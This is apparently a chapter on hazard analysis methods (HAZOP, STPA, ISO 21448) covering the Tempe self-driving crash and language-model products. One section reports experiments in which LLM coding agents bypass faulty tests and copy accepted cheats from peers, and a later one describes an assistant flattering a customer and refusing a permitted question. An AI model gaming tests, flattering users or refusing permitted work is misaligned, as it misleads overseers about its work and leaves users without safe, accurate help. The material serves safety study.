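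The team can then use the measurements to revise the worksheet. Suppose 3,000 encounters produce 12 runs of five misses, an overall rate of 0.4%, which is four times the limit. If nine of the 12 runs involve people walking beside a parked car, the team can replace "incorrect interpretation of camera data" in the cause column with that specific condition.

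## Accidents in which no component deviates

An error rate covers only the outputs that someone counts as wrong. People can also get hurt when every part of a system does what its designers intended, which a search for deviations can miss. This can happen in three ways:

- The intended function is unsafe in some situation. A car that passes a row of parked vans at the speed limit is doing what its designers wanted, but it can't stop in time if a child steps out between them.
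- Parts that each work as designed combine badly. If the software leaves emergency braking to the driver and the driver leaves it to the software, nobody brakes.
- The behaviour appears only when many copies of a component interact. A program that rarely cheats on a task by itself may start cheating once it can read what other copies have done.

Real accidents can mix these with ordinary errors, as a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, did in 2018.

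### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Software was driving the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

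The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman. The software labelled each object and predicted its path from that label and the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
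| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Without them, it couldn't calculate which way she was moving, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

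In their example of LATE, Molloy and McDermid report that the software identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its label at that moment was "bicycle", and it registered an emergency then.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. Because of concerns about false alarms, when the software detected an emergency it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. At 5 m/s³, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than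 the time left when the emergency began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. Her phone had been streaming a video throughout the trip. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

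The car was a Volvo with built-in emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

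### What guidewords would have found

Molloy and McDermid's guidewords fit the perception errors at Tempe well. OTHER THAN covers a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle, INTERMITTENT covers a label that keeps changing, and LATE covers a danger recognised with too little time to stop. These are all deviations when judged against what was actually in the road, so Tempe was not a pure case of an accident in which no component deviated.

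A wrong label did not have to lead to a death. If the software had kept the object's earlier positions, it could have calculated that something was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber later changed the software to do this, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from six months later recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

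The software's later steps that night followed their design. It predicted the path that Uber intended it to predict for a bicycle in a traffic lane, then waited the intended one second before braking. It reported no sensor or system failures. A team that studied prediction and braking separately would find no deviation in either. Molloy and McDermid point out that to see why a changing label is dangerous, analysts need to understand how the system behaves, including that it discards an object's past positions.

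A worksheet could even have hidden the braking problem. If Uber's engineers had filled one in, they might have listed "operator can brake" as the safeguard for each perception error and "software can brake" as the safeguard for an operator who fails to brake. Each row looks acceptable by itself, so someone would have to compare them to notice that, in an emergency, the software at first leaves the braking to the operator.

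### Functional insufficiencies

ISO 26262, the standard that Salay and Czarnecki assessed, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. It calls the sources of these hazards functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits on how well the system performs. A team applying the standard also looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances in which an insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour.

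*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies a light detector that has lost sensitivity mainly under ISO 26262, and airborne particles that scatter a sensor's signal under ISO 21448. A cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside involves both standards. In its 2021 draft of ISO 21448, ISO explicitly includes functions that use machine learning, and concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. The distinction is still useful to a HAZOP team, because the team recognises deviations by comparison with the specification, and a gap in the specification leaves them without that reference.

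Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, work through a hypothetical example. An automated car is passing a row of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. The car follows its lane too fast to stop in time. The analysis then has three parts:

| Part of the analysis | Result |
|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | The car can't correctly predict the behaviour of hidden pedestrians |
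| Gap in the specification | Nobody specified that hidden areas can contain pedestrians |
| Triggering condition | A pedestrian is in a hidden area |

The engineers would add hidden areas to the car's model of its surroundings and require the car to respond to people who might be in them. If the car uses learned components, the training data would also need labelled examples of such areas. A HAZOP team that asked only whether the detector had missed a visible pedestrian would have no reason to request these changes.

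The team could fill in the cause column for SMIRK in the same way. It could write that the network performs poorly on dark clothing in low light, and give a person in a dark coat at dusk as the triggering condition.

Somebody still has to think of the triggering condition. But according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to monitor vehicles once they are in use. In Tempe, the triggering condition was known. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had trained the operators for these pedestrians but had not prepared the software for them.

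### Four questions about every command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a control problem. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. It asks four questions about each command, or control action, to find those that could be unsafe. Finally, it works out how each unsafe control action could come about, for example because a controller relies on a wrong model of what it controls.

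The four questions look familiar next to a list of guidewords. Here they are applied to a command to brake hard:

| Could it be dangerous if the controller... | Matching guidewords | Example |
|---|---|---|
| doesn't give the command? | NO | Software doesn't brake hard because the crash is no longer avoidable |
| gives the command? | AS WELL AS | Software brakes for a false alarm and the car behind hits |
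| gives it too early, too late or out of order? | EARLY, LATE, BEFORE, AFTER | Software waits a second before it may brake |
| stops it too soon or continues it too long? | LESS, MORE (of duration) | Software releases the brakes when an object's label changes |

SHARD's guidewords omission, commission, early and late are close equivalents of most of these questions. The questions in STPA are therefore guidewords too, and swapping one list for the other would probably change few findings. The two methods differ more in the model that the team applies the list to.

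A HAZOP team studying Uber's software might follow the data from the sensors to the brakes. An STPA team would also include in its diagram the operator, who can brake, and Uber's managers, who train and supervise the operators. To analyze what happens if the operator doesn't brake, the team has to look at what information reaches the operator, and the diagram would show no alert at the start of the one-second wait. The team would also ask how managers know whether operators are watching the road. In autumn 2017, Uber cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but the NTSB found that it didn't supervise the operators properly.

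STPA also treats a command as unsafe if it could be dangerous in a given situation, even if the designers intended it. The one-second wait can therefore count as unsafe although it followed the design. A HAZOP team could ask the same question and draw the operator as a node, but it would have to decide to do so, whereas the control structure makes these questions part of STPA.

STPA is not the better choice for every part of a system. Molloy and McDermid think it has merit for a whole vehicle but prefer to study sensing as a flow of information, because a network's report of a lane marking is not a command. They have also found STPA limited where a driver and a car share control, as in Tempe, although analysts can extend the models to handle this. The two approaches can support each other. The draft of ISO 21448, for example, has an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles. Researchers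 have since tried STPA on language-model products.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

The control structure for a test car has only a few controllers, but an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps using tools, may work alongside hundreds of copies of itself. Vaid (2026) tested what happens when such agents can see each other's work in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

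Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted the code.

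These results come from several experiments with the same model, gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

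A HAZOP study of one agent could easily include a row for cheating and attach the 7% rate to it. If 16 agents cheated independently at that rate, about one of them would cheat on average. But the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.93^{16} \approx 69\%$$

and if the check accepts that cheat, most of the others may copy it in the next round. The rate measured on one agent alone says little about the team.

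Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% in networks where the planted honest agents stayed silent and 12% where they posted warnings that the test was faulty. In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well once a check had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

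Every cheat broke a written rule, so each one was a deviation. Another result comes closer to showing harm without a deviation. Some agents saw only the work of six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test. 14% of these agents cheated, while none of the agents who saw an empty record did. The test was defective, but the teammates had followed the rules and the record of their work was accurate.

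How far cheating spreads depends heavily on the model and the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study, however, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rules. But 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems.

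Some evidence of similar behaviour comes from outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from each other through a message board. It adds that it isn't yet clear how strongly the behaviour spread, because the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

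### Guidewords for the messages between machines

Nothing confines guidewords to single components, and a HAZOP team can make the interactions themselves into nodes. Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, did this for a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock to a crusher. A central system assigns the haulers' routes, and wheel loaders can call a hauler when they need one. Muram and colleagues adapted the guidewords to messages, so that MORE can mean a message sent to too many machines, and REVERSE means that the sender and receiver have changed places. These are three of their rows, shortened:

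| Guideword | Deviation | Cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LATE | Wheel loader's position arrives late | Communication link down; GPS signal lost | Hauler doesn't keep a safe distance from other machines |
| INCORRECT | Hauler receives the wrong route | Someone gives a wrong command | Hauler enters an area where people are working |
| OTHER THAN | Task goes to a different hauler | Someone gives a wrong command | Injury or damage to machines |

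A study of one hauler might well miss these hazards, because a hauler that accurately follows the wrong route is working as designed. Muram and colleagues then used fault trees to trace how failures in one machine could spread to others. Their suggested remedies need checking. For the wrong route, they recommend a more efficient networking protocol, but that would not correct a wrong command.

The published causes are nearly all failures of a link, a sensor or a person, or difficult surroundings such as bad light. A hazard can also arise when every message is correct. Suppose two haulers meet on a narrow track and each stops to keep the required distance from the other. Every message arrives on time and every sensor works, but neither hauler can move, and someone may walk onto the track to resolve the deadlock.

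A team could look for such cases by adding a row in which the interaction goes as planned, much as an analyst using SHARD checks the intended operation first. For Uber's software, the row would read "waits one second, as designed", and the consequence would be the car travelling about another 19 metres towards whoever is in the road.

A HAZOP team could treat the record shared by Vaid's agents as a node. Applying OTHER THAN to it would identify a cheat labelled as accepted work, and the team might then ask for the safeguard Vaid recommends, accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. The "as planned" row would be harder to fill in, because few people would guess that showing agents their honest teammates' failures could lead 14% of them to cheat. The team would have to run the agents together and count how many cheat.

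## What a finished study can claim about completeness

A team that has completed its worksheet can say that it applied every guideword to every parameter on its list, and anyone can check this claim about coverage against the worksheet. No HAZOP study can support the claim that the team found every hazard, although it is easy to infer completeness from coverage. Checking completeness would require a full list of the hazards, which nobody has.

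Molloy and McDermid's study of lane centring has 60 combinations of six parameters and ten guidewords. If a team applied all ten guidewords to five of the parameters and four to the sixth, it would cover 54 of the 60 combinations, or 90%. Deleting the sixth parameter would raise its coverage to 100%, although the team would then know less about the car. None of the six parameters covers road grip, so a team could reach full coverage without anyone asking what happens when the car detects an icy bend correctly and takes it at the usual speed.

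### The caveat in the standard

In the first edition of its HAZOP standard, from 2001, IEC warned that there can be "no guarantee that all hazards or operability problems will be identified" and advised engineers not to depend entirely on HAZOP for a complex system. It said a comprehensive study would need parameters that cover every relevant aspect of the design intent and guidewords that cover every deviation. But IEC called the choice of what to examine partly subjective, so a team can follow the whole procedure and still not know whether its parameters cover every relevant aspect.

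The 2001 edition added that a HAZOP study does not cover anything missing from the drawings. Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) quotes two partial remedies from the 2016 edition. The team can apply general prompts, such as access and maintenance, and finish with a "common sense check" against a checklist. Both take little effort and are worth doing, but people mostly base checklists on what has gone wrong before.

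### How much conventional studies miss

Researchers have only occasionally measured how complete a HAZOP study is. Suokas, in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), had people analyse the same system separately, then compared their findings with each other, with those of other methods and with real accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives the HAZOP figures from that work. HAZOP found 89% of the known hazards of the kind it is meant to find, and 71% of the hazards in accident reports. A single HAZOP analysis contained every hazard found by the parallel analyses combined in only one of three experiments. When Suokas also counted deviations and lasting weaknesses in the system, a single analysis contained as little as 50% of the combined findings. In one case the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

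A later Finnish study gave lower figures. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incidents from seven process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged that HAZOP and three other methods would have identified 55% of the contributing factors. The share was 66% for physical equipment, 49% for human actions, and 33% for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and misreadings of the state of the process were the hardest to identify.

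In *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards*, Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) report that figures of about half are common in studies that look back after an incident. Looking back can distort the result in either direction. Hazards that a team found and someone fixed may never cause an accident, so accident records contain too large a share of the hazards that teams missed. But someone who has just read how an accident happened may overestimate the chance that a team would have thought of it.

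Some practitioners think the method does much better than this. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led many thousands of HAZOPs, says a well-run study finds nearly all the scenarios for major accidents. It usually blames the misses on clients who wouldn't pay for a separate study of start-up and similar phases. The firm sells these studies, so it isn't a neutral judge, but its explanation is plausible because a team can't find hazards in a phase it never examines. The conditions for its claim include expert team members from the plant, reasonably current drawings and a good understanding of the process. A team studying a neural network could meet the first two conditions, but understanding the network well is much harder.

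### Two workshops on one day

The clearest test of agreement between teams comes from a London service for patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues ran two workshops there on the same day. Each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and both used the same facilitators and diagram of the work. One group used SWIFT (Structured What If Technique), a relative of HAZOP in which the team uses prompts to raise questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained?" The other used HFMEA (Healthcare Failure Modes and Effects Analysis), in which the team asks how each step could fail and how much each failure would matter.

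| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

(The matches differ slightly because one risk on one list could correspond to two on the other.)

The lists also differed on the serious risks. The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. None of the 12 had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven, including writing down the wrong dose, had no match at all. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards.

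Both groups also missed problems that people in the service already knew about. Neither mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics take blood. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors as a key problem, but both lists largely omitted it. The diagram covered only work under the service's control, but the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services.

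It isn't clear how much of the disagreement came from the methods, because the groups contained different people and one had three times as long as the other. Potts and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which two groups applied the same method to the same process and still found few of the same risks. Most teams never find out how their list would compare with another. In radiotherapy, for instance, *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (2025) found that 49 of 62 studies used a single method.

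### Why a learned component is harder

All of these studies examined systems that people understood fairly well. With a learned component, engineers have to guess the list of parameters, because they have no physical theory to predict which properties of a scene will affect the network. A team could apply every guideword to light, weather and distance without learning that its network also depends on coat colour.

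Teams studying machine-learning models also have less experience to draw on. Suokas and Pyy could collect dozens of incidents from ordinary plants, and a HAZOP team can usually include someone who has run a similar unit for years. Far fewer people have watched a detector fail on the road for that long, and what they learned may not apply to the next detector, even one with the same design.

A study can also become incomplete because the world around the component changes. Plants change too, and Pasman and Rogers, in *HAZOP*, recommend learning from near misses and upsets after a study, both to catch scenarios the team overlooked and to find new ones. But a change to a plant usually starts with someone at the plant, whereas electric scooters appeared on pavements without any action by the people who make pedestrian detectors. A list of postures that had been reasonable became incomplete even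 though the network had not changed.

### Estimating what two teams missed

A team can sometimes estimate how many hazards it missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by tagging and releasing some animals, then checking what share of a second catch has tags. Caseley and colleagues apply this method, called capture–recapture, to hazards.

Suppose two teams study the same system separately. Team A finds 40 hazards, team B finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's hazards. If B would find half of any set of hazards, its 30 must be half of the total, so the total is 60:

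$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60$$

Here *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of hazards each team found, and *n*_AB is the number that both found. Between them the teams found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different hazards, so about 10 remain unfound. Chance alone makes this estimate rough, and a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 50 to 70 for the total number of hazards.

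The larger problem is the assumption that a hazard on A's list is no easier for B to find than any other. Some hazards are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody. In this invented example, team A finds 90% of the easy hazards and 13% of the hard ones, and team B finds 70% and 9%:

| | Actual number | Team A finds | Team B finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy hazards | 30 | 27 | 21 | 19 |
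| Hard hazards | 100 | 13 | 9 | 1 |
| All hazards | 130 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The teams report the same 40, 30 and 20 as before, so the formula still gives 60, but there are actually 130 hazards. The teams have missed 80 of them, rather than the 10 that the formula implies. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy hazards, which makes both teams look more thorough than they are. Hazards that neither team could think of don't affect the estimate. Two engineers with the same training will share many blind spots, and two copies of the same language model will probably share more.

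The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one team knows cameras and the other knows brakes, so their lists overlap less than chance would predict, or when nobody notices that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. Potts and colleagues found about 110 risks across two workshops and estimated a total of 190, counting each partial match as half a match. Counting partial matches as full ones would give a total of about 150, and ignoring them would give about 260.

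Caseley and colleagues tried the method on two contractors competing to supply equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Both used HAZOP along with checklists and past experience. Halfway through the assessment, leaving out some extras that the ministry later dropped, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with 22 in common. One had missed excessive vibration and the other had missed poor ventilation. By the end, the lists held 40 and 41, with 35 in common:

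| | Different hazards listed | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 46 | 46.9 |

A small gap between the number of hazards found and the estimated total is weak evidence that a study is complete. The final gap here was small, but the lists had contained 56 different hazards at the halfway point, nine more than the later estimate of the total. Engineers may have merged some entries or designed some hazards out, and a different auditor did the matching the second time. A large gap is more useful, because it usually means that the teams should keep looking.

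Two teams can identify the same hazard and still disagree about its severity. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two of the other 12, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs, such as the use of more toxic materials, explained some of the disagreements.

### Estimating the chance of a new kind of incident

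Once a system is in use, incident reports allow a different estimate. Suppose engineers have sorted 200 reports about a pedestrian detector into types, and 12 of the reports are the only one of their type. The chance that the next report will be of a new type is then roughly

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{reports}} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%$$

To see why, pick one of the 200 reports at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It would describe something missing from the other 199 only if it were one of the 12. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate, after I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

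At an estimated 6% chance of a new type per report, the next 50 reports would bring up to about three new types. The estimate doesn't give the number of types still to come, or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely people sort the reports. If they file everything under "missed pedestrian", no type appears only once and the estimate is zero. If they record the pedestrian's coat and posture and the light each time, nearly every report becomes its own type. The estimate also assumes the next report comes from the same conditions as the last 200, and it leaves out failures that nobody notices.

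The engineers can also check the worksheet against the same reports, much as Suokas used accident records. The result again depends on the level of detail. All the missed pedestrians fit the row for NO + report of a pedestrian, so by that count the study predicted every one. If only 110 of the 200 reports match a condition that the team had written down, such as dark clothing at dusk, the figure is 55%. The second figure is more useful, because an engineer can do little with a row that fits every failure. Suokas and Pyy similarly expected the methods to cover management and information factors mostly in general terms, and less often in the specific form that contributed to an incident.

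### Guidewords as prompts

A defender of HAZOP could answer that these criticisms hold the method to a standard it was never claimed to meet. On this view, guidewords exist to make people think, and a good study finds hazards nobody had considered. IEC describes the role of guidewords in much the same way, and Suokas compared the HAZOP search to a rule of thumb rather than an algorithm.

*Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* (Menon and Rainer, 2025) builds a family of techniques called X-HAZOP on this idea. These techniques emphasize the discussion that follows a guideword over working through the list by rote. One version is used to find ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, and defines each guideword against what the user expects of the system. MORE, for example, means that the system does more of something than the user expects. This version also doesn't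 need a full design intent, though someone still has to find out what users expect.

Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and narrative analysis tried guideword analysis on Ari, a robot that assists people. They ran out of time before applying all the guidewords. Even so, they identified robot addiction and erosion of the user's confidence using MORE, and deception and loss of trust using OPPOSITE. Two of their hazards, including erosion of confidence, don't appear in the usual published lists. All five thought the discussion after the guidewords was the most useful part.

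The workshop illustrates why coverage is a poor measure of a study's value. A team with low coverage found something new, while a tired team could fill in all 60 rows of the lane-centring worksheet with "incorrect interpretation of camera data". But this was a small pilot, and no second group tried to find hazards without guidewords. The participants believed they would have missed a number of the hazards without the guidewords, which is encouraging but hard to verify. Menon and Rainer also call creativity essential to assuring that a team has addressed all the ethical hazards. The defence that guidewords are only prompts doesn't support that claim, because a lively discussion can't provide this assurance any more than a full worksheet can.

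### What a safety argument can rest on the study

A safety argument is the case that engineers make, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It can rest quite a lot on a HAZOP study if it states the claims precisely. For lane centring, they might look like this:

| Claim | Can the HAZOP study support it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The team considered all 60 combinations of its parameters and guidewords | Yes | Worksheet that includes the rows the team dismissed |
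| Every hazard the team found has an action or a recorded reason for having none | Yes | Links from each row to a requirement and a test |
| The parameters include everything that affects the network's output | No | Varied tests, a second team's list and incident reports can make this more believable |
| No serious hazard remains | No | Nothing can establish this; safeguards that work whatever the cause reduce the harm if it is false |

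A useful claim lies between the second row and the third. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* objects to the idea that completeness is simply impossible, and suggests choosing an objective criterion, showing that the analysis is complete by that criterion, and then asking what the criterion leaves out. SHARD's five guidewords come close to being such a criterion for one output of a network, because it is hard to think of a single faulty output that isn't missing, unwarranted, early, late or wrong in its value. This criterion leaves out the conditions that cause each fault, runs of faults, several outputs failing together, and correct outputs that still lead to harm.

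The safety argument should also state what the study excluded. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, held that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. Potts and colleagues recommend writing down any issue that falls outside a study's scope and reviewing the list regularly in case the scope needs to change. In their HFMEA workshop, someone asked whether patients understood their treatment. The question didn't fit the structure of the exercise, so the group set it aside and it never reached the final results, although earlier work in the service had identified patients' understanding as a central safety issue.

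## Applying guidewords to language model outputs

A pedestrian detector has one job, and its output is a short report about an image. A general-purpose language model can answer a customer, draft a contract or write a ghost story, and its output is text of any length on almost any subject. Some guidewords seem to carry over easily. NO could mean that the model refuses to answer, and PART OF that it leaves something out. To tell whether such readings amount to a HAZOP study or just a list of complaints about chatbots, a team can ask three questions:

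- Can the team name a parameter and say what its value should be? Qi and colleagues note that parameters, which they call attributes, come from expert knowledge, so somebody has to supply them.
- Do the guidewords give distinct readings? If several lead to the same deviation and the same fix, going through the whole list adds little.
- Could two reviewers who read the same output separately agree on whether the deviation occurred? If they can't, nobody can count the deviation or check that a fix worked.

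A language model with no stated use does badly on all three. A ghost story needs invented details, but they are a serious fault in a contract summary, so "truth of the details" has no intended value until someone knows what the text is for. MORE and LESS could refer to length, but nobody has said how long the text should be. Two reviewers would have to guess what the user wanted. A user's request supplies some of this information, for example by asking for 200 words, but a HAZOP team meets before anyone has made a request.

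### A support assistant that only answers questions

Guidewords work much better on a narrower product. Suppose an online shop for household appliances puts a language model on its website to answer questions about products, deliveries and returns. The assistant can search the shop's help pages but can't issue refunds or change orders. A customer writes that the battery of a cordless vacuum cleaner has swollen, which can be a fire risk, and asks how to send it back. According to the help page, customers should stop charging a swollen battery and take it to a recycling point instead of posting it, and the shop will then refund them.

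The node is one reply to one question. The intent is to answer from the help pages, include any safety warning that belongs with the answer, and pass other questions to the staff. This is an illustrative worksheet, with the three tests in place of the usual columns:

| Guideword | Deviation | Parameter with an intended value? | Distinct reading? | Could reviewers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Refuses because the question mentions a fire risk | Yes: the customer gets an answer | Yes | Yes |
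| PART OF | Explains the refund but omits the warning about charging | Yes: required warnings | Yes | Yes |
| AS WELL AS | Gives the right answer and adds a courier service that doesn't exist | Yes: facts on the help page | Yes | Yes |
| OTHER THAN | Explains fluently that swelling is normal and harmless | Yes: facts on the help page | Yes | Yes |
| REVERSE | Instructs the customer to charge the battery fully before returning it | Yes: instructions on the help page | Barely; a special case of OTHER THAN | Yes |
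| MORE | Buries the warning in a page of text | Only if the shop sets a length | Yes | Only with a set length |
| LESS | Gives too little detail to follow | Only if the shop sets a length | No; usually the same as PART OF | Often not |
| EARLY, LATE | Reply arrives after the customer has gone back to charging | Yes: response time | LATE only; a prompt reply does no harm | Yes, with a time limit |
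| BEFORE, AFTER | Packing instructions come before the warning | Yes: order of the steps | One row, since each is the other seen from the opposite end | Yes |

NO, PART OF, AS WELL AS and OTHER THAN pass all three tests, mostly because the shop has a help page about swollen batteries. Without that page, reviewers would need a battery expert to recognise the falsehood. The row for NO also needs a list of questions the assistant should answer, because it should refuse others, such as how to cut a battery open.

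One false sentence can fit several rows. If the reply tells the customer to post the battery with a prepaid label, a reviewer could record a false instruction, a missing warning or an invented label. A sensible rule is to keep two rows separate when they lead to different checks. The shop can check for omissions against a short list of required warnings, but it can't list every detail a model might invent, so it has to compare each claim in the reply with the help pages.

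The cause column has the same weakness as in Molloy and McDermid's camera tables, since "the model generated an unsupported statement" would fit nearly every row. A team could do better by listing faults in the help pages that somebody can find and correct, such as a missing page, an outdated one, or two that contradict each other.

### Measuring whether reviewers agree

The shop can test agreement directly. Suppose two reviewers separately read the same 200 replies, each marks 10 as missing a warning, and only 5 replies are on both lists. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 190 of the 200, or 95%, which sounds excellent. But most replies are fine, so two people marking 10 replies at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

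$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.95 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.47$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so 0.47 is mediocre. The reviewers agreed on a third of the 15 replies that at least one of them marked.

The 10 disputed replies are worth discussing. If the reviewers disagreed because the help page is vague about when a battery counts as swollen, the shop can rewrite the page, which also improves the design intent. If they disagreed because one of them thought the tone was too casual for a fire risk, rewriting the page probably won't settle the disagreement.

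### Flattery and long conversations

Suppose the customer adds that they have owned cordless cleaners for years and will keep an eye on the battery. The assistant compliments their experience and then accurately repeats the help page, including the warning. The compliment makes the warning easier to ignore, and the customer goes on charging. No row in the worksheet covers this failure.

Staff at ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, have warned about this kind of reply in medicine. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* reports their concern that language models respond in ways that keep users engaged and don't correct users' flawed assumptions. ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, added that people stop questioning an answer when it feels helpful and definitive.

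Guidewords can describe flattery once someone has named the right parameter. If the parameter is agreement with the customer, MORE gives flattery and LESS gives needless arguing. But few teams would list "agreement" as a parameter alongside "facts" and "warnings" unless they had already heard of the problem, perhaps when OpenAI withdrew a flattering model update in 2025.

Reviewers may also differ about how much agreement is too much. A metamorphic property, like the one for darkened images of pedestrians, makes this easier to judge. Let *q* be a question and *o* the customer's opinion about the answer. The advice should be the same with and without the opinion:

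$$\text{advice}(q + o) = \text{advice}(q)$$

Two reviewers would probably agree that something has gone wrong if the assistant recommends a recycling point when the customer asks neutrally but says the battery can wait when the customer hopes it can. The check wouldn't catch the compliment in the example, because the advice stayed the same.

A worksheet that examines one reply at a time can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. For example, a customer might mention an odd smell on Monday, a cleaner that gets hot on Wednesday, and a lid that no longer closes on Friday. Each reply might be a reasonable answer to that day's question, but the three messages together describe a dangerous battery. A team could make the whole conversation a node and apply PART OF to the information the customer has given, which would help them identify a reply based only on the latest message as a deviation.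 This works when the danger can be identified from the facts in the messages. But if a lonely customer comes to depend on the assistant over several months, reviewers might agree that the conversation did harm and still disagree about which reply was the first deviation.

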